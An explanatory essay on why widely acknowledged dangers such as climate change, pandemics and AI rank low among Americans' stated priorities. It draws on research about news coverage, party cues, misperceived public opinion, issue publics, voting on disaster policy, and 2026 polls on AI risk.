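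The cycle is less useful for explaining why climate change ranks low in the United States today, because it describes how issues fall from the top and climate change has never topped Gallup's American list. Britain fits better, since people there named the environment more than any other issue in November 2021 before their concern shifted to prices. Even there, the theory describes the decline more than it explains it, because falling coverage, boredom and legislative inaction reinforce one another and Downs offered no way to tell which came first.

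### What party leaders say

The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*. News coverage followed a similar pattern. The sociologist Robert Brulle said in an interview that it peaked in 2007 and 2008 and had declined to about its 2002 level by 2012 (Solving for Pattern, *Robert Brulle*, 2013).

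Coverage may not have been the starting point, although this looks like agenda-setting. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of public concern. Because pollsters had worded their questions differently, the researchers used a method that extracts the movement the questions share. They then compared the index with several possible causes. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) summarized the results for general readers.

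| Possible cause | Effect on concern about climate change |
|---|---|
| Statements by party leaders | Largest of all |
| Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2008 economic collapse | Lowered it |
| Amount of news coverage | Significant |
| The film *An Inconvenient Truth* | Strong, for about a year |
| Major scientific reports, articles in popular science magazines | Slight |
| Droughts, hurricanes, heat waves and floods | None |

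News coverage itself depended largely on party leaders and the economy. On this account, politicians argue about climate change, reporters cover the argument, and readers learn where the politicians they trust stand. Political scientists call the politicians' statements *elite cues*. They save time for nearly everyone, since few people will ever read a climate study.

The timing of events fits this explanation. Concern about climate change grew after Al Gore's film came out in May 2006. It declined in 2007, when Republican politicians began a sustained effort to question how serious the problem was. It recovered briefly in 2009 while House Democrats were pushing a climate bill, then fell sharply when Republicans and conservative groups fought the bill in the Senate.

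Together the factors explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, according to State of the Planet (2012). But nine years contain only 36 quarters, and a model with many possible causes can fit so few observations partly by chance. Two of the three researchers later extended the series to the end of 2013 and this time found that weather did influence concern. They warned that they had probably over-fitted the model. The influence of party leaders still appeared in the longer series, so it is the more dependable finding. However, politicians also watch polls and may attack an issue because the public is already losing interest.

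The same cue can have opposite effects on Democrats and Republicans. When a Democratic leader calls climate change the challenge of the age, Democrats take it as a sign that people like them should care, while Republicans take it as a sign that climate change is a Democratic cause, and further speeches may annoy them more than inform them. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) found signs of this in quarterly data from 2001 to 2014. Partisan media strengthened the views of audiences who already agreed, while coverage in liberal media seemed to make Republicans less concerned. New scientific findings increased concern among Democrats and had no effect on Republicans.

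This explains the wide gap between the parties much better than it explains the low ranking among Democrats. Immigration divides the parties just as sharply, yet about a tenth of the country names it. The difference may be how often leaders talk about each issue. Republican politicians have campaigned on immigration for years, while a Democratic candidate who thinks climate change is real and urgent may still spend most of a speech on healthcare. A Democratic voter could believe everything the candidate says about the climate and reasonably conclude that it isn't the party's first concern. Brulle and colleagues couldn't test this because their index measured how threatened people felt, not how they ranked the threat.

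### Does climate change feel far away?

Guides to talking about climate change often attribute its low priority to *psychological distance*, the feeling that something is remote from oneself. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* explains that a danger can be distant because it would happen later, somewhere else or to other people, or because it may never happen. The idea comes from *construal level theory*, which holds that people think abstractly about distant things, such as rising seas by 2100, and concretely about near ones, such as a wet basement. *Climate Change From a Distance* lists several studies in which people who felt climate change was more distant were also less concerned about it.

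*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) checked three separate claims and found little evidence that distance is the main obstacle. If it were, campaigners could remove it by showing people the effects on their own town.

In 27 opinion polls from around the world, most people said climate change was happening now and nearby, contrary to the claim that most people see it as remote. As early as 1997, 48% of Americans told Gallup that global warming had already begun, Grist reported. A 2011 British study found that over half of its respondents expected effects where they lived. Other researchers have cited the study more than 1,300 times, and many of them have described it as finding the opposite.

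Only nine of 26 studies found that people who felt closer to climate change did more about it, according to Earth.com (2023). In some, people who thought mainly of harm in faraway places were more willing to act. The review's 30 experiments cast the most doubt on the role of distance, since more than 80% found no evidence that making the problem feel nearer led people to support policies, give money or change their habits.

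A later meta-analysis by Sandlund and colleagues, described by Anthropocene Magazine (2026), complicates this conclusion. It found that most people expect climate change to affect others more than themselves. The two results are compatible, since someone in Ohio can believe that warming has arrived there and still expect the worst effects in Florida.

A study of 59,440 people in 63 countries compared 11 ways of changing opinion about the climate. An exercise designed to make climate change feel closer increased belief in the threat more than any of the others, according to *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*. But most people already believe in the threat, so making it feel nearer may persuade some of the remaining doubters without changing where anyone ranks it.

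Van Valkengoed and colleagues mostly examined studies of action and policy support, so they didn't settle whether distance lowers priority. The wording experiments by Yeager and colleagues come closer to testing this, since far more people named global warming when asked about the world and the future than when asked about the country today. But the question's wording set that distance, and respondents could leave warming out of an answer about the country today without feeling that it was remote.

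### After a flood or a fire

Studies of people who have lived through a disaster have produced inconsistent results, even though the experience should make the risk feel less distant. Much seems to depend on what people think caused the disaster.

*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, with 71,922 people in 68 countries. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policies, but blaming climate change for extreme weather did. The second result does not show that blame increases support, because people who already care about climate change are more likely to blame it for a storm.

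In *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure than survey answers. In August and September 2025, 1,451 Democrats and Republicans chose repeatedly between two options that traded off a cash bonus for themselves against carbon emissions. The emissions were real, because the researchers traded emission certificates according to the choices. Both amounts stayed hidden until participants moved the cursor over them, so the researchers could time how long each person looked at the money and at the carbon.

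Democrats spent relatively more time looking at the carbon information, and their odds of choosing the option that was better for the climate were about twice those of Republicans. The researchers also checked official weather records for each participant's county. Recent extreme weather was not associated with attention to carbon and didn't change the gap between the parties, whether the researchers counted events over one month or twelve. People who blamed climate change for such weather looked at the carbon information longer, regardless of party.

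Australia gives more support to the idea that disasters change minds. The share of Australians "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, and the psychologist Ben Newell considers the Black Summer bushfires of 2019–20 almost certainly part of the reason, in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). If so, the effect lasted at least two years, longer than that of Gore's film. But there is no way to know how concern would have changed without the fires, and they filled the news for months, so people far from the smoke also experienced them through the media. The increase may therefore owe as much to coverage as to personal experience.

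Party also influences what people learn from a disaster. Wyss and colleagues cite a study in which wildfires increased support for climate-related ballot measures only in Democratic areas. *Studying extreme events* likewise concludes that disasters often reinforce opinions instead of changing them.

These studies measured concern, attention or policy support, so how long any effect on priority lasts remains largely unknown. A local disaster could hardly move a national poll. If a hurricane hit 2% of the population and made a tenth of those people name climate change when they otherwise wouldn't have, the national figure would rise by 0.2 percentage points, too little for Gallup to detect.

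### Wrong about the neighbors

Campaigners who keep saying that the public sees climate change as remote may discourage action. Van Valkengoed told Grist that people may do less about the problem if they believe others don't take it seriously.

Americans underestimate one another's support for popular climate policies. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 adults in the spring of 2021 to estimate what percentage of the country held various opinions. They compared the estimates with Yale program surveys from the same year that used the same policy descriptions.

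| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least "somewhat" worried about the climate | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low on each item. The average guess was at least 20 points too low in every state, including liberal ones. Education made almost no difference. People with a doctorate were off by 27 points, and people who hadn't finished high school were off by 28. Politics mattered more, with the very conservative underestimating by 33 points and the very liberal by 22.

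Psychologists call a shared mistake about what others think *pluralistic ignorance*, and it can sustain itself. For example, seven of ten colleagues at lunch might support a carbon tax while all ten believe that about four do. The seven think they are outnumbered, so they talk about football. If one of the three opponents then complains about climate taxes, the only opinion anyone has heard on the subject confirms what they already believed. Weber similarly says in *Climate change measures are a lot more popular than Americans think* (Roston, 2022) that people avoid the subject at dinner parties and at work, where colleagues might stereotype them, and so never learn what others think.

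Silence also affects politics. Sparkman told Princeton University (2022) that supporters who think they are alone conclude there is little they can do in a democracy. Politicians may also underestimate public support. Sparkman and colleagues cite research in which many congressional staffers underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts.

The mistake may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. Someone guessing how many Americans "support" a carbon tax may picture only people who would accept higher fuel bills or write to a senator, not everyone who would say yes in a survey. By that standard, 37% could be too high. Many guesses also clustered around 50% and 25%, perhaps because people with no real idea chose a round number. Sparkman and colleagues took the link between misjudgment and silence from earlier work, including a study of students, and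 didn't observe anyone keeping quiet themselves.

*Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) reports a survey of 467 farmers and 1,200 other people in Ireland. Respondents said how worried they were about climate change and how willing they were to act, then estimated the same for farmers and the public. Every group underestimated the public. Everyone except farmers also underestimated farmers, and people in the countryside were no more accurate than people in cities.

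The survey also found a *false consensus effect*, in which people assume that others resemble them. Worried people thought others were more worried than unworried people did. This effect was larger than the overall underestimate. Both can exist at once, because a worried person's guess can be higher than an unworried person's and still be too low. This makes the theory of silence somewhat less troubling, since the people with the strongest reason to speak up are also the least likely to feel alone.

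Even if most supporters do stay quiet, the effect on priority is indirect, because a person talking to a Gallup interviewer can name any issue without worrying about offending neighbors. Misjudging others could still matter if Johns is right that some respondents name whatever seems to top the national agenda, since people who never hear anyone mention climate change are unlikely to think it is at the top.

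### How strong the evidence is for each

News coverage is the best-supported of these explanations for low priority. Researchers have compared it directly with what people call the country's most important problem, and experiments have shown that viewers rate an issue as more important after seeing more stories about it. Party leaders' statements are the next best supported. Brulle and colleagues found that these statements tracked worry about the climate more closely than any other factor they tested, but the data are limited and participants in those studies didn't have to rank issues against each other. The two influences also overlap too much to be added together, because much political news reports what party leaders said.

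Americans' tendency to underestimate one another's support is better established than either of these, but its effects are much less certain. A convincing test would tell a random half of a sample the true figures, then check whether that half talked about climate change more over the following months, and named it as a priority more often, than the other half.

The feeling that a risk is distant is the weakest of the explanations, because most people don't have it and reducing it seldom changes what they do. Disasters might still lead people to prioritize a risk, but probably with help from reporters and politicians. People in a flooded town may blame climate change, poor drainage or bad luck, depending largely on who explains the flood to them.

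## How priorities become votes and policy

People who rank a danger first may still vote as they would have anyway. A priority affects a vote only if the voter sees a difference between the candidates on the issue, believes the winner could do something about it, and cares about it more than party loyalty. Even in an emergency, any of these conditions can be missing.

For *Still Not Important Enough?*, Guntermann and Lenz surveyed 3,704 Americans about the presidential candidates in August 2020, when 35% of the public named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem. Joe Biden supported mask requirements, while Donald Trump had ridiculed masks, though he also once called them patriotic. Only 39% of respondents rated Biden as more supportive of a mask requirement than Trump, compared with the 19% expected from guessing alone. Among Trump's voters, 56% thought he favored a mask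 requirement. Many people seem to have assumed that the candidate they liked agreed with them.

People who had lost a close friend or relative to the virus did slightly worse on the mask question (34%) than everyone else (40%). The bereaved differed from other people in many ways, so grief probably didn't cause the gap, but it clearly hadn't led them to learn the candidates' positions. About three quarters of voters leaned toward strict measures against the virus, yet 40% of those still intended to vote for Trump. Views on the virus matched votes much more closely among people who knew where the candidates stood. But some of these people may have taken their views from their candidate, so teaching everyone else the candidates' positions might have changed fewer votes than this suggests.

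Doubts about what politicians can achieve may matter just as much. Someone terrified of an engineered virus can reasonably think that their member of Congress has no way to stop one, and so vote based on taxes instead.

Party loyalty is the hardest of the three obstacles to overcome. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison measured it by asking 743 Americans in December 2016 to choose between pairs of invented presidential candidates, one Democrat and one Republican. The candidates' personal traits and positions on five issues varied at random. People were about 22 percentage points more likely to choose their own party's candidate than the other party's.

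A week earlier, the same people had rated how important each of the five issues was to them. One issue was cap and trade, a system that limits carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to pollute. People who considered it extremely important gave the candidates' positions on it about as much weight as people who considered it unimportant.

Leeper and Robison found nearly the same in surveys of real presidential elections from 1980 to 2008, extending Niemi and Bartels's earlier result. They had 48 measures of how close voters were to the candidates on an issue and how important voters said the issue was. Only eight showed closeness mattering significantly more to people who rated the issue as more important, and chance alone would have produced two or three.

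### Issue publics

If high ratings don't predict votes, an issue must get its influence from a smaller and more committed group. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this group an issue public. He found that most Americans had no consistent ideology and that many answered policy questions almost at random, but he also argued that different controversies engage different people. A wheat farmer might follow every change in crop subsidies and have no real opinion on foreign aid.

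According to psychologist Jon Krosnick's 1990 research review, *Government policy and citizen passion*, citizens who attach great personal importance to an issue think about it often, see the candidates as further apart on it, seldom change their minds about it, and tend to base their presidential vote on it. The country contains many small groups of such citizens, each concerned with a particular issue, and most people belong to very few of them. Which issues people care about this much depends on their interests, the social groups they identify with and the values they cherish.

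*Municipal Issue Publics*, by Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, shows how small these groups can be. In a 2025 Canadian survey, 45% of respondents could name a local issue they cared about deeply. Their answers formed 32 issue publics, on subjects including housing, policing, climate policy and snow removal, with an average of about 1.4% of the population in each. Not everyone who cares deeply about an issue votes on it, so the groups who do must be smaller still.

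Krosnick's claim that people vote on the issues they consider important conflicts with Leeper and Robison's results. They point out that Krosnick's own evidence from 1988 was mixed. Importance strengthened the link between issues and votes in eight of 13 tests, but in only two once Krosnick took party and ideology into account.

The two accounts may, however, describe different people. Leeper and Robison compared voters who gave high and low importance ratings, and a high rating is far too common to identify a passionate minority. If an issue public made up 3% of voters, their experimental sample would have included about 22 of its members, too few to study separately. Leeper and Robison also chose the issues, and they acknowledge that many respondents may have cared more about something else. Their studies therefore show that importance ratings are a poor guide to voting, as the earlier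 evidence suggested, but do not establish whether small issue publics vote on their issue.

### How 3% can outweigh 70%

Suppose 100,000 people vote in an election and one candidate leads 51% to 49%. An issue public of 3,000 voters (3%) cares enough about one danger to change their votes over it. They are split between the candidates like everyone else, so 1,530 of them support the leader. Another 70,000 voters tell pollsters that the danger is serious but would never change sides over it.

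| What happens | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their vote | 51,000 | 49,000 |
| 70,000 voters become more worried, but none switches | 51,000 | 49,000 |
| 1,001 members of the issue public leave the leader for the rival | 49,999 | 50,001 |
| All 1,530 of the leader's supporters in the issue public stay home | 49,470 | 49,000 |
| 1,001 switch to the rival, and 1,001 people on the other side of the issue switch to the leader | 51,000 | 49,000 |

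Each person who switches reduces the lead by two votes, because the leader loses one and the rival gains one, while each person who stays home reduces it by only one. So 1,001 switchers reverse the result, but 1,530 abstainers cannot.

Even so, about two thirds of the leader's supporters in the issue public must switch, which is a lot to expect when party loyalty is strong. The rival must also offer something better on the issue. If both candidates ignore the danger or promise the same law, the 3,000 have no reason to switch.

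The last row of the table shows why a small group can have more influence on one issue than on another. Gun owners and supporters of gun control both vote based on gun policy, so a politician who pleases one group can lose the other. Almost no one wants a pandemic, but voters can still oppose measures to reduce a risk, such as a fuel tax that drivers would have to pay.

The same 3,000 people would not change the result of a landslide. But politicians can't know in advance how close an election will be, and they can see an issue public donating, volunteering and writing letters long before election day.

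### Climate change as a voting issue

Voters often say that a candidate's position on climate change would matter to them. In spring 2022, 58% of registered voters said they would rather vote for a candidate who supported action on climate change, and 17% preferred one who opposed it, according to Olano in *Chart*. The question included no information about either candidate's party, record or economic plan.

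The environmental scientist Matthew Burgess and colleagues concluded in *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections* (2024) that climate opinion probably cost Republicans the presidency in 2020. They used data from the Voter Study Group, a nonpartisan organization that surveyed thousands of voters in 2016 and 2020.

The researchers predicted each person's vote from demographics and opinions on 22 issues, including how important the person considered climate change. They used logistic regression, the standard model for an outcome with two possibilities, and a probability forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They then estimated how the 2020 result would have changed if voters had felt differently about the parties' climate positions.

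*Putting climate on the ballot* (Burgess, 2024) reports that climate opinion could have moved the national margin toward Biden by three percentage points or more. Biden won Georgia by about 0.2% of the vote and Wisconsin by about 0.6%, so he would probably have lost the election if his national margin had been three points smaller.

The 2020 figures also show why this estimate is uncertain. Sixty-seven percent of voters rated climate change as somewhat or very important, and 77% of those voters chose Biden. That is about 52% of all voters, roughly Biden's entire share of the national vote, so nearly everyone who voted for him must have rated climate change as important. When a rating follows party this closely, it is hard to distinguish statistically between people who chose Biden because of climate change and Democrats who worry about it because other Democrats do. Controlling for 21 other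 issues helps but can't rule out the second explanation.

A three-point effect is also less remarkable in an election this close, because any issue worth a single point could have changed the result in Wisconsin. Several issues may each have been "decisive" in that sense.

The estimate is still a good reason not to treat the most-important-problem question as a forecast of votes. An issue can influence voters without being their top concern. Burgess's explanation is plausible, though the analysis couldn't test it. Moderate voters may distrust a candidate who denies well-established science, even if climate change isn't their main concern. The economy could also be voters' top concern without deciding their choice between candidates who both promise lower prices.

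Experiments with invented candidates can separate an issue's effect on votes from the effect of party. For *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?*, Alvarez and Morrier (2025) surveyed 2,109 registered voters just after the 2022 midterms. The voters gave their opinions on 19 proposals, then chose one candidate for Congress from each of six pairs. The candidates were described only by their positions on two of the proposals. Alvarez and Morrier measured how much more likely people were to choose a candidate who agreed with them on a proposal than one who disagreed.

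| Proposal | Effect of agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Replace the Electoral College with a national popular vote | 35.7 |
| Guarantee abortion rights in federal law | 35.4 |
| Let immigrants who are in the country illegally stay legally | 32.9 |
| Tax corporations on their carbon emissions | 28.9 |
| Require power companies to use more renewable energy | 27.1 |
| Plant a trillion trees | 25.8 |
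| Give tax credits for carbon capture technology | 24.8 |
| Give more incentives for hybrid and electric cars | 24.7 |
| Cut the top rate of income tax | 14.1 |

An effect of 28.9 points means that people chose candidates who shared their view of the carbon tax about 64% of the time, and candidates who didn't about 36% of the time. Climate proposals ranked in the middle or lower half of the list, but their effects were much closer to those of abortion and immigration than one would expect from people's answers to an open question about the country's problems.

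The experiment probably overstates how much climate change affects how people vote. The candidates had no party labels, and with only two positions to look at, voters could hardly overlook one about the climate. Voters had also just stated their opinions, which may have made them want to choose consistently. Leeper and Robison waited a week between the two steps for this reason. The experiment shows that voters will use a candidate's climate position when they are shown it, but this happens much less often in a real campaign, where candidates can leave climate change out of their speeches.

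### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Voters can judge a politician's response to a disaster by the aid they receive. Preparedness is harder to judge because its benefit is damage that never happens. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters reward both response and preparedness. The study combined data on election results, disaster damage and federal spending in American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and examined how each county's votes changed when federal spending there changed.

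Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defenses and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference.

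Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Spending on debris removal won no extra votes, although it also came after the disaster. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study can't show whether people would reward a grant to strengthen their own roof. But voters' apparent indifference to the future may partly be a preference for money paid directly to them.

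The word "myopic" in the title means that voters rewarded spending after a disaster but not before it. They didn't simply forget earlier relief, since they rewarded relief from two or three years before an election about as much as relief from the final year.

This indifference was expensive if Healy and Malhotra's estimate of the return on preparedness is right. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Dividing the second amount by the first gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar. To add the savings in later cycles, they assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that flood walls and other investments lose 6% of their value each year. Over four years those rates compound to 17% and 26%:

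total saving per dollar = $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The $15 is an average, and the standard error of the damage estimate implies a plausible range of about $3 to $27. Governments presumably build the most useful defenses first, so the next dollar would save less than the average one. Even the low end of the range would justify more spending. The federal government was spending about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

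Voters do sometimes pay for preparedness after seeing a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control with 64% of the vote. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted yes, although most of the money was for other parts of the state.

Such support may not last. Late in 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection the top concern. The later question allowed one answer instead of two, which explains some of the fall but probably not most of it.

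Pandemic preparedness shares nearly all the features that made flood defenses politically unrewarding. Stockpiled masks and laboratories that monitor new viruses are collective goods, and nobody sees the outbreaks they keep from spreading. A president who funds them may leave office years before they are needed. Politicians can more easily take credit for relief. When Congress sent most American adults up to $1,200 in the spring of 2020, the Treasury printed Trump's name on the paper checks.

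Healy and Malhotra suggest that their findings may apply to preventive medicine. But because they compared counties, they couldn't detect whether voters rewarded a program that protected the whole country equally, as most pandemic preparedness does. They also note that airport security received large investments after the September 11 attacks. Passengers can see this kind of preparedness, and they have already watched on television the danger it addresses.

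### When policy follows opinion

The federal government spent $195 million a year on preparedness even though this spending won no votes, so winning votes can't be the only reason governments adopt policies. Political scientists have studied for decades how often and under what conditions governments do what the public wants.

Paul Burstein's review *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) covered 30 studies. Public opinion had some effect on policy in about three quarters of the cases where researchers looked for one, and an important effect in at least a third. The effect was stronger when the public cared more about the issue, and it generally remained when researchers accounted for interest groups. Burstein warned that researchers mostly study issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about. The results are therefore weak evidence of how governments treat opinion on obscure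 issues.

Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compared opinion with government budgets in the United States, Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). They described the public as a thermostat. If P* is the amount of policy people want and P is the amount they are getting, then their demand for more, R, is the difference:

R = P* − P

Suppose people want 10 units of flood protection and have 4, so the gap, R, is 6. If the government raises protection to 7, R falls to 3. Fewer people will tell pollsters that the government should do more, even though no one's concern about floods has fallen.

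Soroka and Wlezien found that governments tended to move spending in the direction the public wanted, and that the public then adjusted its demands. Both responses were generally clearer in areas people cared about. A danger can therefore influence policy without being anyone's top priority, but low public interest weakens the pressure on politicians and makes people less able to notice what politicians have done.

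Researchers disagree about whose opinions affect policy. Martin Gilens argued in 2005 that American policy was almost unrelated to what people with low and middle incomes wanted. In 2026, the political scientist Enns traced this influential result partly to analyzing only policies on which income groups disagreed. That choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in parts of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. The same problem can distort comparisons between men and women or between parties. The criticism weakens the case that ordinary voters have no influence, but doesn't establish how much they have.

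Organized interests have an advantage on issues the public doesn't follow. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examined rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, and company managers usually got the rules they wanted. They had expertise that legislators lacked, and governments often let them help write the rules in informal committees. Culpepper argued that managers lose much of this advantage when an issue becomes prominent, as executive pay did, because politicians then have to worry about voters.

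On this account, low public priority affects who shapes a policy more than whether there is one. Companies that want to avoid regulation benefit when voters pay little attention, but scientists or campaigners with access to the right officials can benefit too. Their larger difficulty is that they must usually outmaneuver opponents with more money and staff.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

The largest climate law in American history passed when few voters ranked climate change as their top concern. President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, a few months before the midterm elections. The law was named for inflation, which voters were worried about, but it provided about $370 billion over ten years for energy and climate measures, mostly as tax credits for things like wind farms, solar panels and electric cars.

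The Inflation Reduction Act passed Congress without any Republican votes. Democrats held half the seats in the Senate and used a budget procedure that prevents the minority from blocking a bill, and Vice President Kamala Harris cast the deciding vote. In practice, the law's passage depended on Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from coal-producing West Virginia, who agreed to a smaller package after more than a year of negotiation.

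The act shows that a government can spend heavily on a danger that doesn't top the public's list of priorities. Priority may still have mattered, because some Democrats did put climate change first. In the news networks' entrance poll at the Iowa caucuses in February 2020, about a fifth of Democratic participants chose it as their most important issue from a list of four, second only to healthcare. Candidates for the party's nomination had good reason to promise a large climate program, and Biden did. An issue public can have more influence in a primary than in a general election, because fewer people vote and they can't choose between the candidates by party.

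The law's design also limited opposition. It gave households and companies tax credits rather than charging them a carbon tax. Many manufacturers stood to gain, so some organized interests supported the law.

Congress could undo the law with as narrow a majority as had passed it. In July 2025, with Republicans in control of both chambers, it ended or cut short many of the credits. Republicans also controlled Congress in 2017, but they failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, after months of protests and angry town-hall meetings. Two cases can't prove that a law is safer when the public makes it a priority, and the Republican majorities differed. But people who might have lost their health insurance knew what was at stake and told their representatives, while homeowners who hadn't yet bought solar panels had less to lose.

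## What Americans believe about AI and where they rank it

In late September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Earlier that month, 1% named computers or technology when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. This gap between concern and priority looks much like the one for climate change, although Republicans and Democrats are far closer on AI.

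Most of the autumn's polls on AI followed a burst of alarming news, so they recorded opinion when AI's dangers were getting unusual attention. In September a researcher quit Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

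### Most Americans accept the danger

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, took the same week. Landymore describes a third poll, for Politico.

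| Poll, all September 2026 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults, September 24–27 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, September 24–28 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
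| AP-NORC | Importance of the government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Politico, over 2,000 adults | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds "moderate" or higher, 22% very small or none |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

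Party affects these answers much less than it affects answers about climate change. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. The gap is wider on the speed of AI development, which about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans call "too fast". But the parties are 54 points apart on whether the effects of global warming have begun. Republican disbelief explained little of climate change's low rank and can explain even less of AI's.

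Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards in a question that mentioned slower development, but this is limited evidence that people would give something up for safety. A majority already think AI is moving too fast, so slower development isn't much of a sacrifice for them, and some would welcome it. A harder test would ask people to accept something they dislike, such as higher taxes to pay for inspectors or letting China take the lead. AP-NORC came close to testing the second. Slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with China as highly important, compared with about 80% for human control, though they rated the two goals separately and didn't have to choose between them.

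Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that people preferred slowing to stopping. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered it.

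### Being concerned and expecting it to happen

People can be concerned about a disaster without expecting it, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Quinnipiac's wording, that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, is doubly hedged, so a person who puts the chance at 2% can truthfully say, and perhaps should say, that they are very concerned.

Politico asked how large the chance was, which comes closer to measuring expectation, though "moderate" could mean 10% to one person and 50% to another. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity. That is a surprisingly large minority, but less than a quarter of the share who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. Landymore's headline calls the majority "terrified", but a question about likelihood doesn't measure emotion.

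A third step is expecting the disaster soon. Quinnipiac's question about "future AI systems" set no date, but the research group Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods when it surveyed 2,444 American adults in the spring of 2023. It estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In the same survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Both extinction figures may well have risen since, given how much more capable AI has become. But the gap between them shows how many people can accept a danger and place it decades away, where it hardly competes with immediate concerns such as rent.

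Other questions are conditional. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that advises Democrats, asked what would happen *if* AI became more intelligent than humans, and 69% said it would be mostly harmful to people, while 17% said mostly beneficial (Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*). Someone who thinks such AI is impossible could give the same answer as someone who expects it next year.

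Many of these opinions also seem unsettled, because the share of people who were optimistic depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about "the future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

### Where AI ranks

The results for priority range from 1% to 35%, and most of the difference comes from the format.

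| Survey | What people did | AI | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | Named the country's most important problem | 1% (computers and technology) | 31% |
| Pew, July 6–12, 1,793 adults | Named the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about | 2% (technology and AI) | 27% |
| Gallup, October 1–19, registered voters | Rated how important each issue was to their vote | 30% "extremely important" (data-center construction) | 50% |
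| AP-NORC, October 8–12, 1,119 adults | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | 85% |

The last two figures for AI and data centers come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The five issues it lists from the AP-NORC poll add up to 337%, so people could evidently choose as many as they liked, and the 35% for AI does not show a large bloc of AI voters. AI came last of the five, while the cost of living got 84%, healthcare 69% and the Iran war 64%.

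Data-center construction is a separate issue from AI. A voter worried about noise or farmland can rate it as extremely important and have no opinion about machines escaping human control. The 30% is still high for a subject that few people would have recognized as a political issue a few years earlier, compared with 47% for the Iran war.

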